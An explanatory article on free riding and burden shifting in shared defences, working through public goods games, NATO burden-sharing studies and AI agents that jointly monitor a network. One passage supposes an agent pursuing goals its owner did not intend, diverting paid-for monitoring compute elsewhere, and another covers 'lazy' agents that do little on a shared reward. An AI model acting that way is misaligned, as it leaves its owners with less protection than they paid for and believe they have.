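# Free Riding and Burden Shifting in Defensive Coalitions of AI Agents and Their Developers

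## What are free riding and burden shifting in a shared defence?

A defensive coalition is a group of separate parties that protect themselves against a shared threat, with or without a formal agreement. Its members may be states, companies or AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Defence takes money, computing time or attention, and each member's contribution usually also partly protects the others. A member free rides when it benefits from this shared defence but contributes less than it would if it took its effect on the others into account. Burden shifting is moving a cost, a task or an attack from one member to another. Both are part of the wider subject of burden sharing, or how members divide the expense and work of a common defence.

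Suppose five firms share a computer network, and each runs an AI agent that reads the traffic for signs of an intruder. Reading traffic takes computing resources that the firm could sell or use elsewhere. When any one agent catches an intruder, all five firms are rid of it. Even a firm with no malicious intent therefore has a reason to have its agent watch less, perhaps by checking one connection in ten. That firm saves computing resources, and the other four bear most of the added risk.

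Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions under which such a temptation arises. What a member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, the member would probably lose more by contributing than it would gain, and its choice has little effect on theirs. The five firms can easily meet all three. If the others are watching, a firm is fairly safe without watching, and if they are not, its own agent will not protect it. When every firm reasons this way and nobody watches, there is a free rider problem but, as Cullity points out, no free riding, because there is no defence to benefit from.

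The firms' protection is a public good because nobody can shut anyone else out of it and one party's use does not diminish it. A club good, such as a theatre performance, is a shared benefit that its providers can withhold from those who don't contribute. The economist James Buchanan analysed such goods in 1965. The same agent can produce both kinds. Throwing an intruder off the shared network helps every firm on it, whereas a list of the intruder's known addresses helps only the firms that receive it. With a club good, contributing members can press the rest to contribute by threatening to exclude them. But this works only if they actually exclude those who don't. Cullity's example is publicly funded health care, where providers could turn non-payers away but do not, so people still have a reason to dodge the tax.

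### The public goods game

The usual model of this situation is the linear public goods game. Experimenters have long run it with people, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) is one of several recent works that run it with language models. Suppose each of the five firms has 10 units of computing and decides how much to put into a common watch. Each unit in the pool prevents two units' worth of damage, and all five firms share the benefit equally. If every firm contributes all its units, the pool of 50 becomes 100 and each firm ends with 20. If no firm contributes, each keeps its 10. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 40 becomes 80 and each firm receives 16. The four contributors end with 16, while the free rider also keeps its original 10 and ends with 26.

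| Other firms that pay | A firm that pays ends with | A firm that does not pay ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 |

In every row, a member gets 6 units more by not contributing, because each unit it puts in the pool brings it only 0.4 units back, while the other 1.6 go to the rest of the group. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no member gains by changing its own choice alone, and this game has only one, in which nobody contributes. The game is a social dilemma, since each party does better by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. *Translucent Players* (2016) formally defines a social dilemma as a game with a single Nash equilibrium and a single outcome that maximises total welfare, where every player prefers the welfare-maximising outcome to the equilibrium. Here, each member ends up with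 10 units in the equilibrium and 20 if everyone contributes.

A coalition can be worth keeping for the members who pay for it, even when others free ride. In the table, three firms that pay for the watch end with 12 each, more than the 10 they would have with no watch. The other two firms get 22 each without paying, so each of the three would still gain by dropping out.

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the general payoff to a member as

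payoff = *e* − *c* + *m* × (sum of all contributions)

where *e* is what the member starts with, *c* is what it contributes and *m* is what each unit in the pool returns to each member. The game is a dilemma when *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1, for *n* members. In the example *m* is 2/5. One can say the same thing with the multiplier *r*, which equals *m* times *n* and must lie between 1 and *n*. As *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains, below 1 cooperation brings the group no benefit, and above *n* a member gains by contributing whatever the others do. So the dilemma depends on the price of defence. If watching became three times as cheap, so that a unit bought six units of protection, each firm would get 1.2 units back for every unit it spent and would pay without any arrangement.

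The benefit of watching seldom grows linearly, since the first hours catch more than the hundredth. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) treats the more general case, in which each member contributes until the benefit it gets from the last unit equals the cost, and ignores the benefit to everyone else. For example, suppose an hour of watching costs one unit, and a further hour is worth 10/*G* units to each of the five firms when they already watch for *G* hours in total. A firm that counts only its own gain stops adding hours once the total reaches 10. Counting the gains of all five, a further hour is worth 50/*G*, so the firms should continue to 50. With a hundred firms, the total would still stop at 10, but the best total would be 1,000.

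David Hume observed in the 1730s that cooperation is harder in large groups. In a passage that Cullity quotes, he writes that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse and "would lay the whole burden on others".

### When a cost moves and when protection falls

Hume's phrase covers two different things. One is free riding that visibly reduces protection, as in the linear game. When one firm withholds its 10 units, no other firm has a selfish reason to replace them, so the pool shrinks. The free rider gains 6 units, the other four firms lose 4 each, and the five together are 10 units worse off.

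The version with hours turns out differently. Suppose each of the five firms watches for two hours, 10 in all, and one announces it will stop. At 8 hours, another hour is worth 1.25 units to each remaining firm and costs it one, so the other four each increase their watch to two and a half hours, which restores the total to 10. The network is as safe as before, but the burden has shifted, with two units of cost moving from the firm that stopped to the other four. The total of 10 was already 40 hours short of the best total, so there was free riding before the announcement and it continues afterwards. The effect of a firm stopping therefore depends on how the others respond, and a firm that expects them to cover for it has more reason to stop first.

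Burden shifting can be done openly. In February 2026 NATO announced that European officers would take over all three of its Joint Force Commands, the headquarters that lead operations in a crisis. *Spending Isn't Enough*, a piece by the American advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, describes this as a possible first step from burden sharing to burden shifting, and argues for more of it. Lawfare reports that the US National Security Strategy of November 2025 uses both terms in the heading of one of its priorities. Calling an open transfer of this kind burden shifting does not imply that it is fair or unfair, or that it leaves the alliance stronger or weaker.

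The member that spends least on a shared defence is not necessarily free riding, because members differ in what they stand to gain and in what they can afford. Defense Priorities, a think tank critical of US alliance commitments, observes that many allies in Western and Central Europe spend less because they face few threats, while South Korea and others with hostile neighbours spend more. It adds that even these high spenders spend less than they would without American protection. If so, a country can spend a great deal and still rely on its ally. But spending figures alone cannot establish this, because they do not show what South Korea would have spent without the alliance.

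A member is free riding if it contributes less than it would if it counted the others' gains. If one of the five firms has to rent hardware and pays three units for each hour of watching, the best plan for the group leaves the watching to the other four, so this firm is not free riding when it contributes nothing. If instead all five have the same costs and each watches for two hours, all five are free riding even though they contribute equally, because the best plan has each of them watch for ten. Experimenters can make this comparison in a laboratory game because they set the payoffs. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate the payoffs, and the next section describes how alliance researchers do this.

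### Whose interests an agent serves

So far each firm and its agent have counted as one party, but they can be separate parties. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) allows for agents that pursue their own objectives and agents that pursue those of a principal, the person or body on whose behalf they act. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts groups of agents by whether their objectives are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed. Agents with identical objectives can still fail to coordinate, but not because of selfish incentives. Free riding out of self-interest requires objectives that only partly overlap. This leaves three situations to distinguish in a defensive coalition.

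An agent may have goals that its owner did not intend, and these can conflict with the goals of its owner or of any other agent. For example, a firm may want a full watch and pay for one while its agent spends the computing time on something else. This problem could arise even among five agents that belong to a single firm.

The agents in the opening example act for rival owners. Each agent may want nothing for itself and do exactly what its firm asks, but it still carries out a conflict between the firms. Hammond and colleagues state that better alignment, in the sense of making each agent serve its owner more faithfully, cannot prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. It may even make matters worse, because people often refrain from selfish moves that are tedious to carry out, and an agent can do the tedious work for them. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant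 that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. On a shared network, the equivalent would be an agent that adjusts its monitoring minute by minute according to what the neighbours' agents are doing.

Agents can also learn as a team on one shared reward, as they do in CAGE Challenge 4, the closest simulated counterpart of the five firms. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) describes this test environment for automated network defence, in which five agents guard seven zones of one network. When an agent restores an infected machine to a clean state, the environment deducts a penalty from the reward all five share. An agent avoids no penalty by leaving this work to the others, so the simulation leaves out the five firms' incentive to free ride.

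When agents share a reward, the score does not show which of them earned it. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) and many other works call this the credit assignment problem. Singh and colleagues note that their defenders receive rewards unrelated to anything they did, since each acts on its own part of the network. An agent may then learn to do very little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent difficulty, both in older learning systems and in teams of language models. Zhang's survey of such teams, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), is organised partly around the related observation that credit becomes diffuse when every agent receives the same amount. A lazy agent's idleness has a different cause from a selfish firm's,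 though the two look alike from outside, because the agent gains nothing at its teammates' expense and would itself score higher if it worked.

The way designers divide the reward can still create a true conflict within a team. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) reports a test in a simulated kitchen where only one agent can supply the ingredients. The agents learned to cooperate when they shared credit for the intermediate steps. When only the acting chef received that credit, with the team's total unchanged, the supplier's useful deliveries fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode and the team's return dropped to 0.4.

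A team reward does not necessarily shape how agents behave outside the team either. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to work as an organisation on a single collective reward, then tested successive versions of the model in a public goods game that was not part of the training. Average contributions reached 81% of what the players held, fell to 31% fifty training steps later and ended at about 50%. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. This is one model in one game, but it is evidence against assuming that agents trained on a shared reward will treat an unfamiliar coalition as their team.

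### What stands in for direct evidence

Few experiments have AI agents with separate owners defend something together. Even for teams with a single owner, most of the evidence comes from simulations. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no network defender in production that learned to respond to attacks by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Schroeder de Witt calls the security of interacting agents neglected and says research on it is scattered across many fields.

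We therefore have to rely on other kinds of evidence, each of which fits some of the situations above better than others. Military alliances, companies that exchange information about attackers, and AI developers that fund common defences all resemble agents with rival owners. Their members face real threats and spend real money, but they are slow, few and run by people. Teams in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents train in one shared environment, show how a reward scheme produces idleness or effort, usually in small artificial worlds. Games between language models involve the most similar agents, and some are also fairly similar to defence in structure. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a collective risk dilemma, in which disaster follows unless a minimum number of players contribute to preventing it. However, the players choose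 only whether to contribute, and they face a fixed threshold, whereas a real coalition would face an attacker who looks for the member that has stopped watching.

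## Why do the largest allies tend to pay the most?

Since about 1960 the United States has accounted for an average of 36% of its alliances' gross domestic product (GDP) and more than 61% of their defence spending, according to the Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank that wants a smaller American military role abroad. Cato calls this "cheap-riding" because most allies do pay something. Every president from Eisenhower to Biden has complained about the gap. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that governments acting sensibly in their own national interest would produce much the same pattern. Some observers in the 1960s instead attributed it to American virtue and a lack of responsibility elsewhere.

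### Three allies and one enemy

Olson and Zeckhauser treat the security an alliance provides as a public good among its members. Like the firms choosing their hours of watching, each government counts only its own country's gain and treats whatever its allies buy as protection it already has. Olson and Zeckhauser also assume a total-effort defence, in which protection depends on the sum of the contributions rather than on the smallest or largest one.

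In a simple example, three allies face the same enemy and have *D* units of protection in all, each costing 1. The largest ally values this protection at 6 ln *D*, the middle one at 3 ln *D* and the smallest at ln *D*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each further unit is worth less than the one before, with a value of 6/*D* to the largest ally, 3/*D* to the middle one and 1/*D* to the smallest. Without allies, each country would keep buying until another unit was worth only the 1 it cost, so the largest would buy 6 units, the middle one 3 and the smallest 1.

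Now they form an alliance, and at first each keeps the forces it had. The total is 10, where a further unit is worth 0.6 to the largest ally, 0.3 to the middle one and 0.1 to the smallest. Each unit costs 1, which is more than it is worth to any of them, so all three cut back. The smallest has no reason to buy anything while the total exceeds 1, and the middle one has no reason to while it exceeds 3. The largest stops cutting when the total reaches 6. In the only Nash equilibrium, the largest ally buys 6 units and the others buy none.

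The largest ally gets 60% of the value of each unit but pays for all of them, so its burden is out of proportion to its benefit. The alliance also has too little protection. It has 6 units, but the best total is 10, because a further unit is worth 10/*D* to the three allies together. The largest ally is no better or worse off than it would be alone, since it would buy the same 6 units at the same cost. The middle ally pays nothing and gets twice the protection it would have bought for itself.

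"Largest" in this theory means the country that values protection most. That is usually because it is the richest, but Olson and Zeckhauser say the reason can also be geography, history or ideology. If two allies are equally rich, the theory predicts that the one more worried about the enemy will bear more than its share of the burden. Much of the later dispute about the theory concerns this point.

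Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that the largest ally could simply refuse to pay until the others did. The country that values the alliance's forces most loses most by withholding its own, and it has little to gain, since even a successful threat would extract only a small contribution from a small country. A threat to let an ally fall is even less credible, because the ally's fall would strengthen the enemy. Once the large country signs the treaty, it also loses its strongest bargaining option, which was to withhold its promise to help.

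### When spending depends on income

In the example the smaller allies pay nothing, but most real allies pay something. The example gives this extreme result because it assumes that what each country wants depends only on how much protection exists, not on how much money the country has left. Olson and Zeckhauser's full model drops that assumption. Free protection leaves a government with more money to spend, just as a rise in income would, and a government with more money wants somewhat more of most things, including protection.

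Suppose two countries have incomes of 60 and 45, and each wants to devote a third of its means to protection, counting the protection it gets free from the other as part of its means. (A third would be a wartime figure, but it keeps the numbers round.) Alone, they would spend 20 and 15. As allies, they settle at 18 and 3. The smaller country has means of 63, its own 45 plus the 18 it receives, so it wants 21 units of protection and buys the 3 it lacks. The larger country also has means of 63, its own 60 plus the 3 it receives, so it buys 18. The larger country therefore spends 30% of its income on protection and the smaller less than 7%, even though the smaller has three-quarters of the larger's income and the same preferences.

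A country's own defence spending does not fall, however, if it puts its whole windfall back into defence. Olson and Zeckhauser expected this in all-out war or extreme insecurity, and pointed out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American mobilisation added to Allied strength. The burden is then no longer lopsided, but the total is still too small because each country still ignores what its forces are worth to the others.

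### The first test on NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory using 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP, and by the share of GNP they spent on defence. If larger allies carry more than their share, the two rankings should agree. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.49 for 1964, which is statistically significant at the 5% level, and 0.635 for 1960.

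With only fourteen countries, the correlation depends heavily on two of them. The United States was first in both rankings. Without it, the correlation among the other thirteen is 0.36, too low to be significant in so small a group. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share, 7.7%, and removing only Portugal raises the correlation to 0.73.

The second NATO test looked at shared pipelines and supply depots, which the allies paid for by negotiated percentages. Each ally paid only part of every addition, which changed its incentives. If the three allies in the example paid 60%, 30% and 10% of each unit, all three would want 10 units. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected that larger allies would no longer tend to spend a larger share of their income on these facilities. The pattern actually reversed, with a correlation of −0.54 between national income and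 the share of income spent on them. By their figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the group's income and 74% of its military spending, but paid only 37% of the bill for pipelines and depots.

This comparison is better evidence than the first correlation because it holds the countries fixed and varies how they pay. It is still imperfect, because smaller allies had their own reasons to pay. As Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged, the facilities stood in continental Europe, became the property of the host countries and brought them foreign currency.

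### When defence also buys private benefits

Portugal spent heavily because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the army it raised for that war also added to NATO's strength. From the 1970s onwards, Todd Sandler and several co-authors built the joint-product model around such cases. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) presents a defence budget as yielding several products, some of which allies can share more fully than others.

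Nuclear deterrence is the form of defense closest to a public good, because a credible promise to retaliate for an attack on any ally protects fifteen countries about as well as ten. Conventional forces are less easily shared, because troops guarding one stretch of border cannot guard another at the same time. Other spending helps only the country that pays. Sandler and Murdoch's examples include British operations in Northern Ireland and the Falklands, and Greek and Turkish forces in Cyprus. Free riding depends on the proportion of the total benefit from which a country can exclude its allies, because no country can get that part from another's spending.

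In the example with three allies, suppose that half of the value each ally places on protection depends on the alliance's total forces and half depends only on its own. The largest ally then values protection at 3 ln *D* plus 3 times the natural log of its own purchases, and the others' values split in the same way. Without allies, the three would still buy 6, 3 and 1, and the best total for the group is still 10.

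| Part of the value that only the buyer receives | Largest buys | Middle buys | Smallest buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Half | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| All | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

With half the value private, everyone contributes and the total comes closer to 10. The largest ally still pays about 68% of the cost for 60% of the value, so some free riding remains. With all the value private, there is no free riding but also no shared defence. Olson and Zeckhauser had already noted that allies who distrust one another may defend themselves better, because each keeps larger forces for private reasons.

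The model also predicts when free riding should rise and fall. Until 1966, NATO relied mainly on the threat of massive American nuclear retaliation. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a doctrine of responding to an attack in proportion, which required each ally to have conventional forces. An ally that neglected these forces might draw an attack, so free riding should have declined after 1967. Sandler and Murdoch report that the correlation between size and burden did weaken at about that time. Earlier studies had found the correlation significant for 1950 to 1966 but insignificant in the first years of flexible response, except in 1973. Sandler and Murdoch found no significant correlation in any year from 1988 to 1999.

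Sandler and Murdoch also compared each ally's share of NATO's costs with its estimated share of the benefits, which was the average of its shares of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47% of the total and received 1.54% of the benefits, while France paid 8.45% and received 6.39%. They found no systematic difference between the two sets of shares in any year of the 1990s. This is weaker evidence than it seems that allies paid in proportion to their benefits, because a test on 15 countries can easily miss a real difference, and weighting the three measures equally is a guess, as they admit.

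### Does size predict who free rides?

Plümper and Neumayer (2015) objected in *Free-riding in alliances* that a gap in spending as a share of GDP may reflect a difference in strategic ambition, which is a problem for all the correlations above. The United States has troops and interests around the world and would spend heavily on defence even without NATO, whereas Denmark's strategic interests do not reach beyond the North Atlantic and north-western Europe. The paper proposes looking at growth in spending instead, since global ambitions raise the level of a budget but need not make it grow faster every year.

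Their data cover 12 of the smaller allies from 1956 to 1988, with 395 observations. For each country they estimated how strongly its military spending responded to growth in American spending, and how strongly it responded to Soviet growth in years when that was faster. An ally that fully matches either country's growth has a combined response of 1, and they call any country below 1 a free rider. West Germany scored about 0.63, Norway 0.51 and Canada −0.15. Only Portugal, at 1.12, was clearly above 1. West Germany's result depended on the model specification, but the other ten stayed below 1 in every check, including one that left out the Vietnam War years.

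So nearly all the smaller allies counted as free riders, as the 1966 theory predicts. But the smallest did not free ride more than the rest, and the correlation between free riding and GDP was 0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Distance from the Warsaw Pact mattered instead. With Portugal excluded as an outlier, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea did markedly less free riding (a correlation of −0.72).

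Plümper and Neumayer conclude that the second half of the theory, about size, is wrong. Their conclusion seems right if size means GDP, but it is less clear if size means how much a country values protection, as Olson and Zeckhauser defined it. A country next to the Warsaw Pact had more to fear, so under Olson and Zeckhauser's theory it should have paid more. The finding therefore counts against using GDP to predict free riding, but much less against the reasoning in the three-ally example.

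One weakness of their measure is that a country scores badly if it starts from a high level of spending and lets its budget shrink, but well if it starts from almost nothing and keeps pace. Britain spent 7% of its GNP on defence in 1964, more than any other ally except the United States and Portugal, yet by this measure it was the heaviest free rider of the twelve, at −0.36. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge the problem with starting levels and describe their threshold as a plausible definition, not a correct one. The threshold also does not measure what an ally would spend if it counted its partners' gains.

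Josh Alley also reassessed the link with size and concluded that free riding based on economic weight is unusual in alliances, according to the Statecraft Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Virginia. The lab gives two possible reasons: alliance security is only partly a public good, and allies bargain over what each will pay.

E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* develops the second reason and contradicts Olson and Zeckhauser's view that large allies have little leverage. During the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to build up its defences much more successfully than it pressed Japan, although Japan hosted as many American troops and had an economy 25 times as large. Unlike Japan, South Korea shared a land border with its enemy, so a threat to withdraw troops frightened it far more. West Germany, also on the front line,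 became one of NATO's highest spenders while 250,000 American soldiers were stationed there.

If bargaining matters this much, low spending can be part of a deal. A protector may tolerate it in return for military bases or trade terms, or because an ally that can defend itself is harder to influence. In *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, Lanoszka argues that European allies only appear to be free riding today, because they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for American protection. On that view, they made a contribution that defence budgets do not record. This is a fair objection to inferring free riding from spending alone, but it does not explain why spending differs so much among countries under the same bargain.

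Other researchers still find a good deal of free riding. They test whether an ally spends less when its neighbours or the United States spend more, as the smaller countries in the three-ally example do. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, found this pattern in all three periods they examined. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, broke down budgets for 1991 to 2022 and found it most strongly in spending on equipment, then in operations and maintenance, and then in personnel. *Free Riding Reconsidered* finds a larger effect in the long run than in the short run, as one would expect of budgets that change slowly, and faults earlier work for neglecting how much each year's budget depends on the last. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of NATO Member States' Defense Spending* notes that there is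 little consensus on how large free riding is or what form it takes. Part of the disagreement is over the definition. Plümper and Neumayer count an ally as a free rider if it raises its budget by 1% when the United States raises its own by 3%, whereas the other studies look for allies that spend less when others spend more.

### Agreements between pairs of countries

NATO is one large alliance with a single treaty, but most new defence cooperation since 1990 has taken the form of bilateral agreements, in which two countries arrange joint exercises, training, arms trade or intelligence sharing. If free riding grows with the number of partners, a country that signs many of these agreements should spend less on defence.

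Kinne and Kang (2023), in *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks*, found the opposite for individual agreements. They grouped countries into defence-spending bands one percentage point of GDP wide, and modelled how spending and the choice of partners influenced each other from 1990 onwards. Each additional agreement raised a country's odds of moving up a band by about 9%. Their explanation is that partners in a bilateral agreement can retaliate. The benefit is a club good shared by only two countries, so if one stops contributing, the other can withhold its own intelligence or cancel the exercises without harming a third.

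The effect was weaker when a country's partners also had agreements with one another. Each pair of partners linked in this way lowered the odds of moving up a band by about 2%, and a country with many partners can have hundreds of linked pairs. Going from no agreements to 25 multiplied the odds by about eight if none of the partners were linked. If 15% of the possible pairs were linked, the increase disappeared.

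The lower spending in dense networks could come from free riding or from efficiency. Where several partners depend on the same cooperation, one of them cannot punish a shirker without hurting the others, which invites free riding. But partners that adopt common standards also save money. The United States kept separate rules for sharing secrets with Japan and with South Korea because those two countries had no common arrangement, and this slowed cooperation against North Korea. Kinne and Kang separated the explanations by noting that a country can free ride only if its partners spend on defense. If free riding were the cause, triangles should reduce a country's spending more when its partners spend heavily. They found no significant effect of that kind, though triangles still reduced spending in general.

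The result favours the efficiency explanation, but it rests partly on a null finding, and Kinne and Kang call it a first step. They measured spending, not the security it bought. To show that dense networks deliver the same protection for less money, researchers would have to measure the protection too, for instance by checking whether joint exercises and operations continue as budgets fall.

### NATO's new targets and American burden shifting

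At the June 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members agreed to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence and a further 1.5% on related investments by 2035. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that European allies and Canada raised their core spending by nearly 20% in 2025. It projects that in 2026 five allies will reach the 3.5% target for core defence and 17 will reach the 1.5% target for related investments.

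In its National Security Strategy of November 2025, the Trump administration calls for burden shifting, which asks wealthy allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions rather than just contribute more. Under its National Defense Strategy of January 2026, Europe is to take primary responsibility for its own conventional defence, with more limited American support. Olson and Zeckhauser thought it useless to lecture allies about fair shares, because the small contributions of small countries were "securely grounded in their national interests". A credible American plan to do less, unlike a lecture, reduces the protection that allies can expect to receive free.

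There are at least three possible reasons for the rise in spending, and they have different implications for the theory.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made protection more valuable to European countries. If the middle ally's valuation rises from 3 to 5 in the example where half the value is private, its purchases rise from 1.9 to 3.5, the largest ally's fall from 5.0 to 4.6, and the total rises from 7.4 to 8.6. The theory therefore predicts that European countries would buy more protection after the invasion, and that the increase would be greatest in those nearest Russia.

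American pressure works differently. If the largest ally's own valuation falls from 6 to 4 because it has turned to other threats, its purchases drop from 5.0 to 3.1. The middle ally's purchases rise only from 1.9 to 2.0, and the total falls to 5.7. In this model, allies replace only a small part of what a retreating protector withdraws, so their budgets can rise while the alliance gets weaker. But if the allies fear that the protector will not come at all, each has to plan as if it were alone, and the middle ally would want to buy 3. If American pressure produced the rise by creating that fear, Olson and Zeckhauser underestimated what a large ally can achieve by threatening to leave.

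According to the theory, the target should not affect what governments spend, because an unenforced promise changes neither the value of protection nor its cost. If governments do spend more because they promised to, keeping the promise must bring them a private benefit, through reputation or domestic politics, that the model leaves out.

The published totals cannot separate the effects of the new target, the Russian threat and American pressure, but the timing helps a little. Most governments had passed their 2025 budgets before the summit, so the target can hardly explain much of that year's increase, though it may matter more from 2026 on. Seventeen allies expect to meet the 1.5% guideline and only five the 3.5% one, perhaps because the broader category is easier to fill with spending already planned, which would let allies comply without spending more. The Russian threat and American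 pressure are harder to separate because they probably reinforce each other. The cases of South Korea and West Germany suggest that a threat to withdraw works best on an ally that already fears attack. Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing allies at different distances from Russia, before and after the change in American policy. A jump in 2025 in countries far from the front would suggest that American pressure was the cause.

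In 2023 E-International Relations warned that the spending increases after the invasion might stall, citing Germany's second thoughts. The allies' combined spending has kept rising. But a 20% rise in spending need not mean 20% more protection, especially if many countries are ordering the same scarce equipment at once.

### From states to AI agents

The three-ally example can also apply to AI agents with separate owners on a shared network. If one agent guards a payment system while the others guard public web pages, and each faithfully serves its owner, the one with the most to lose will do most of the watching and the others will do less. That agent may not be the one with the most computing power. Plümper and Neumayer's result on distance from the enemy is a reason for caution here, because a coalition that expected contributions to follow wealth would look for free riders among the wrong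 members.

The joint-product model also applies to AI agents, for the same reason. An agent that inspects its own firm's machines protects that firm first, though what it finds may also help the others. An agent that monitors the shared part of the network produces little that benefits only its owner, so we should expect this task to attract less effort. The lesson from Kinne and Kang is that a fall in monitoring hours after agents link up is not in itself evidence of free riding, because agents that adopt common alert formats may need fewer hours. This is easier to test with AI agents than with alliances, because an experimenter can stage the same attack before and after the link and check whether the agents still catch it, whereas historical conflicts can't be rerun with different levels of military spending.

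Some features of alliances that limit free riding have no counterpart among agents. Governments maintain armies partly because soldiers and arms workers vote, and because a domestic arms industry wants orders. An agent has no payroll to protect or voters to answer to. George and Sandler found that allies free ride less on personnel than on equipment, which fits the explanation about soldiers' votes better than the one about arms orders. A state that wants to lean on its allies must also get the cut through a parliament, and may need years to rebuild what it gave up. An agent can stop watching within seconds of noticing that its neighbours are alert, and start again as quickly, so agents could settle into the lopsided equilibrium far sooner than states do.

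Bargaining also differs when agents defend rival companies. Olson and Zeckhauser contrasted alliances with industries in which a few firms compete. An ally loses when another ally falls, whereas a firm may gain when a competitor goes bankrupt. These agents are in both positions. An intruder who gets into one company may move on to the next, which gives the others a reason to help, but the breach may also send the victim's customers to its rivals. A threat to leave a rival undefended would therefore be easier to believe than an American threat to abandon Denmark.

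## Is a coalition as safe as its total effort, its weakest member or its strongest?

In the three-ally example, a unit of protection counts the same whoever provides it. This assumption holds for pooled monitoring, where an hour by one firm's agent is as good as an hour by another's. It fails when one firm leaves a server on the network unpatched, meaning without the update that closes a known flaw, because an intruder can enter there however carefully the other firms have updated theirs. It also fails in the search for a fix to a new flaw, because once one team has found the fix, the other teams' work adds nothing.

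The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out these three cases in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. If the members contribute *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the protection *D* they all receive is:

| Type of defence | Protection | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *D* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | Pooled monitoring |
| Weakest link | *D* = the smallest *x* | One unpatched entry point |
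| Best shot | *D* = the largest *x* | One team that finds the fix |

Many real defences mix these types. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) covers the range between total effort and weakest link by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and weighting each one. Setting every weight to 1 gives total effort, and giving weight only to the smallest contribution gives weakest link. A network with some internal barriers lies in between, because the worst-kept server matters most but monitoring elsewhere still catches some of the intruders who get in through it.

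### What the same three members would supply

Suppose again that three members value protection at 6 ln *D*, 3 ln *D* and ln *D*, and that each unit costs 1. Alone, they would buy 6, 3 and 1 units. When protection depended on their total effort, they bought only 6 units between them, the amount the largest member would buy alone, although 10 would have been best for the group.

Suppose all three members of a weakest-link defence keep to the same level of effort, *L*. A member that raises its effort alone spends more and gains nothing, because the minimum doesn't change. If a member cuts its effort, it saves 1 per unit but loses the protection that unit gave it, which is worth 1/*L* to the smallest member. The smallest member therefore cuts back whenever *L* is above 1, and the other two follow because their extra effort no longer protects anyone. At or below 1, no member gains by cutting,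 so every common level up to 1 is a Nash equilibrium and no higher level is.

Another unit of *L* is worth 10/*L* to the group and costs 3, one for each member, so the best level for the group is 10/3. Raising *L* from 1 to 10/3 would make the largest member better off by about 4.9 and the middle one by 1.3, but the smallest worse off by 1.1. The smallest member therefore has good reason to refuse unless someone compensates it. The other two also contribute only 1 each, but they are not free riding, because contributing more would protect no one while the smallest stays at 1.

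In a best-shot defence only the largest contribution counts, so the group does best if one member supplies 10 and the others nothing. Both equilibria fall short of this. In one, the largest member supplies 6. In the other, the middle member supplies 3 and the largest supplies nothing, even though it would prefer 6. In a total-effort defence the largest could reach 6 by adding 3 units, but here it would have to supply all 6 itself, much as a second team searching for a fix has to start from the beginning. The largest member values going from 3 to 6 at 6 ln 2, or about 4.2 units of effort, which is less than the 6 it would have to supply. The smallest member cannot be the only supplier in equilibrium, because it would stop at 1, and either of the others would gain by replacing it.

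Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the work always falling to the member that has the most to gain relative to its costs. This omits a second equilibrium, in which another member does the work. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) finds that equilibrium in a model where a weakest-link group of defenders faces a best-shot group of attackers. The attackers who value the prize most may free ride, leaving all the work to one who values it less.

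| Type of defence | What the members supply | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 6 | 10 |
| Weakest link | at most 1 | 10/3 |
| Best shot | 6 or 3 | 10 |

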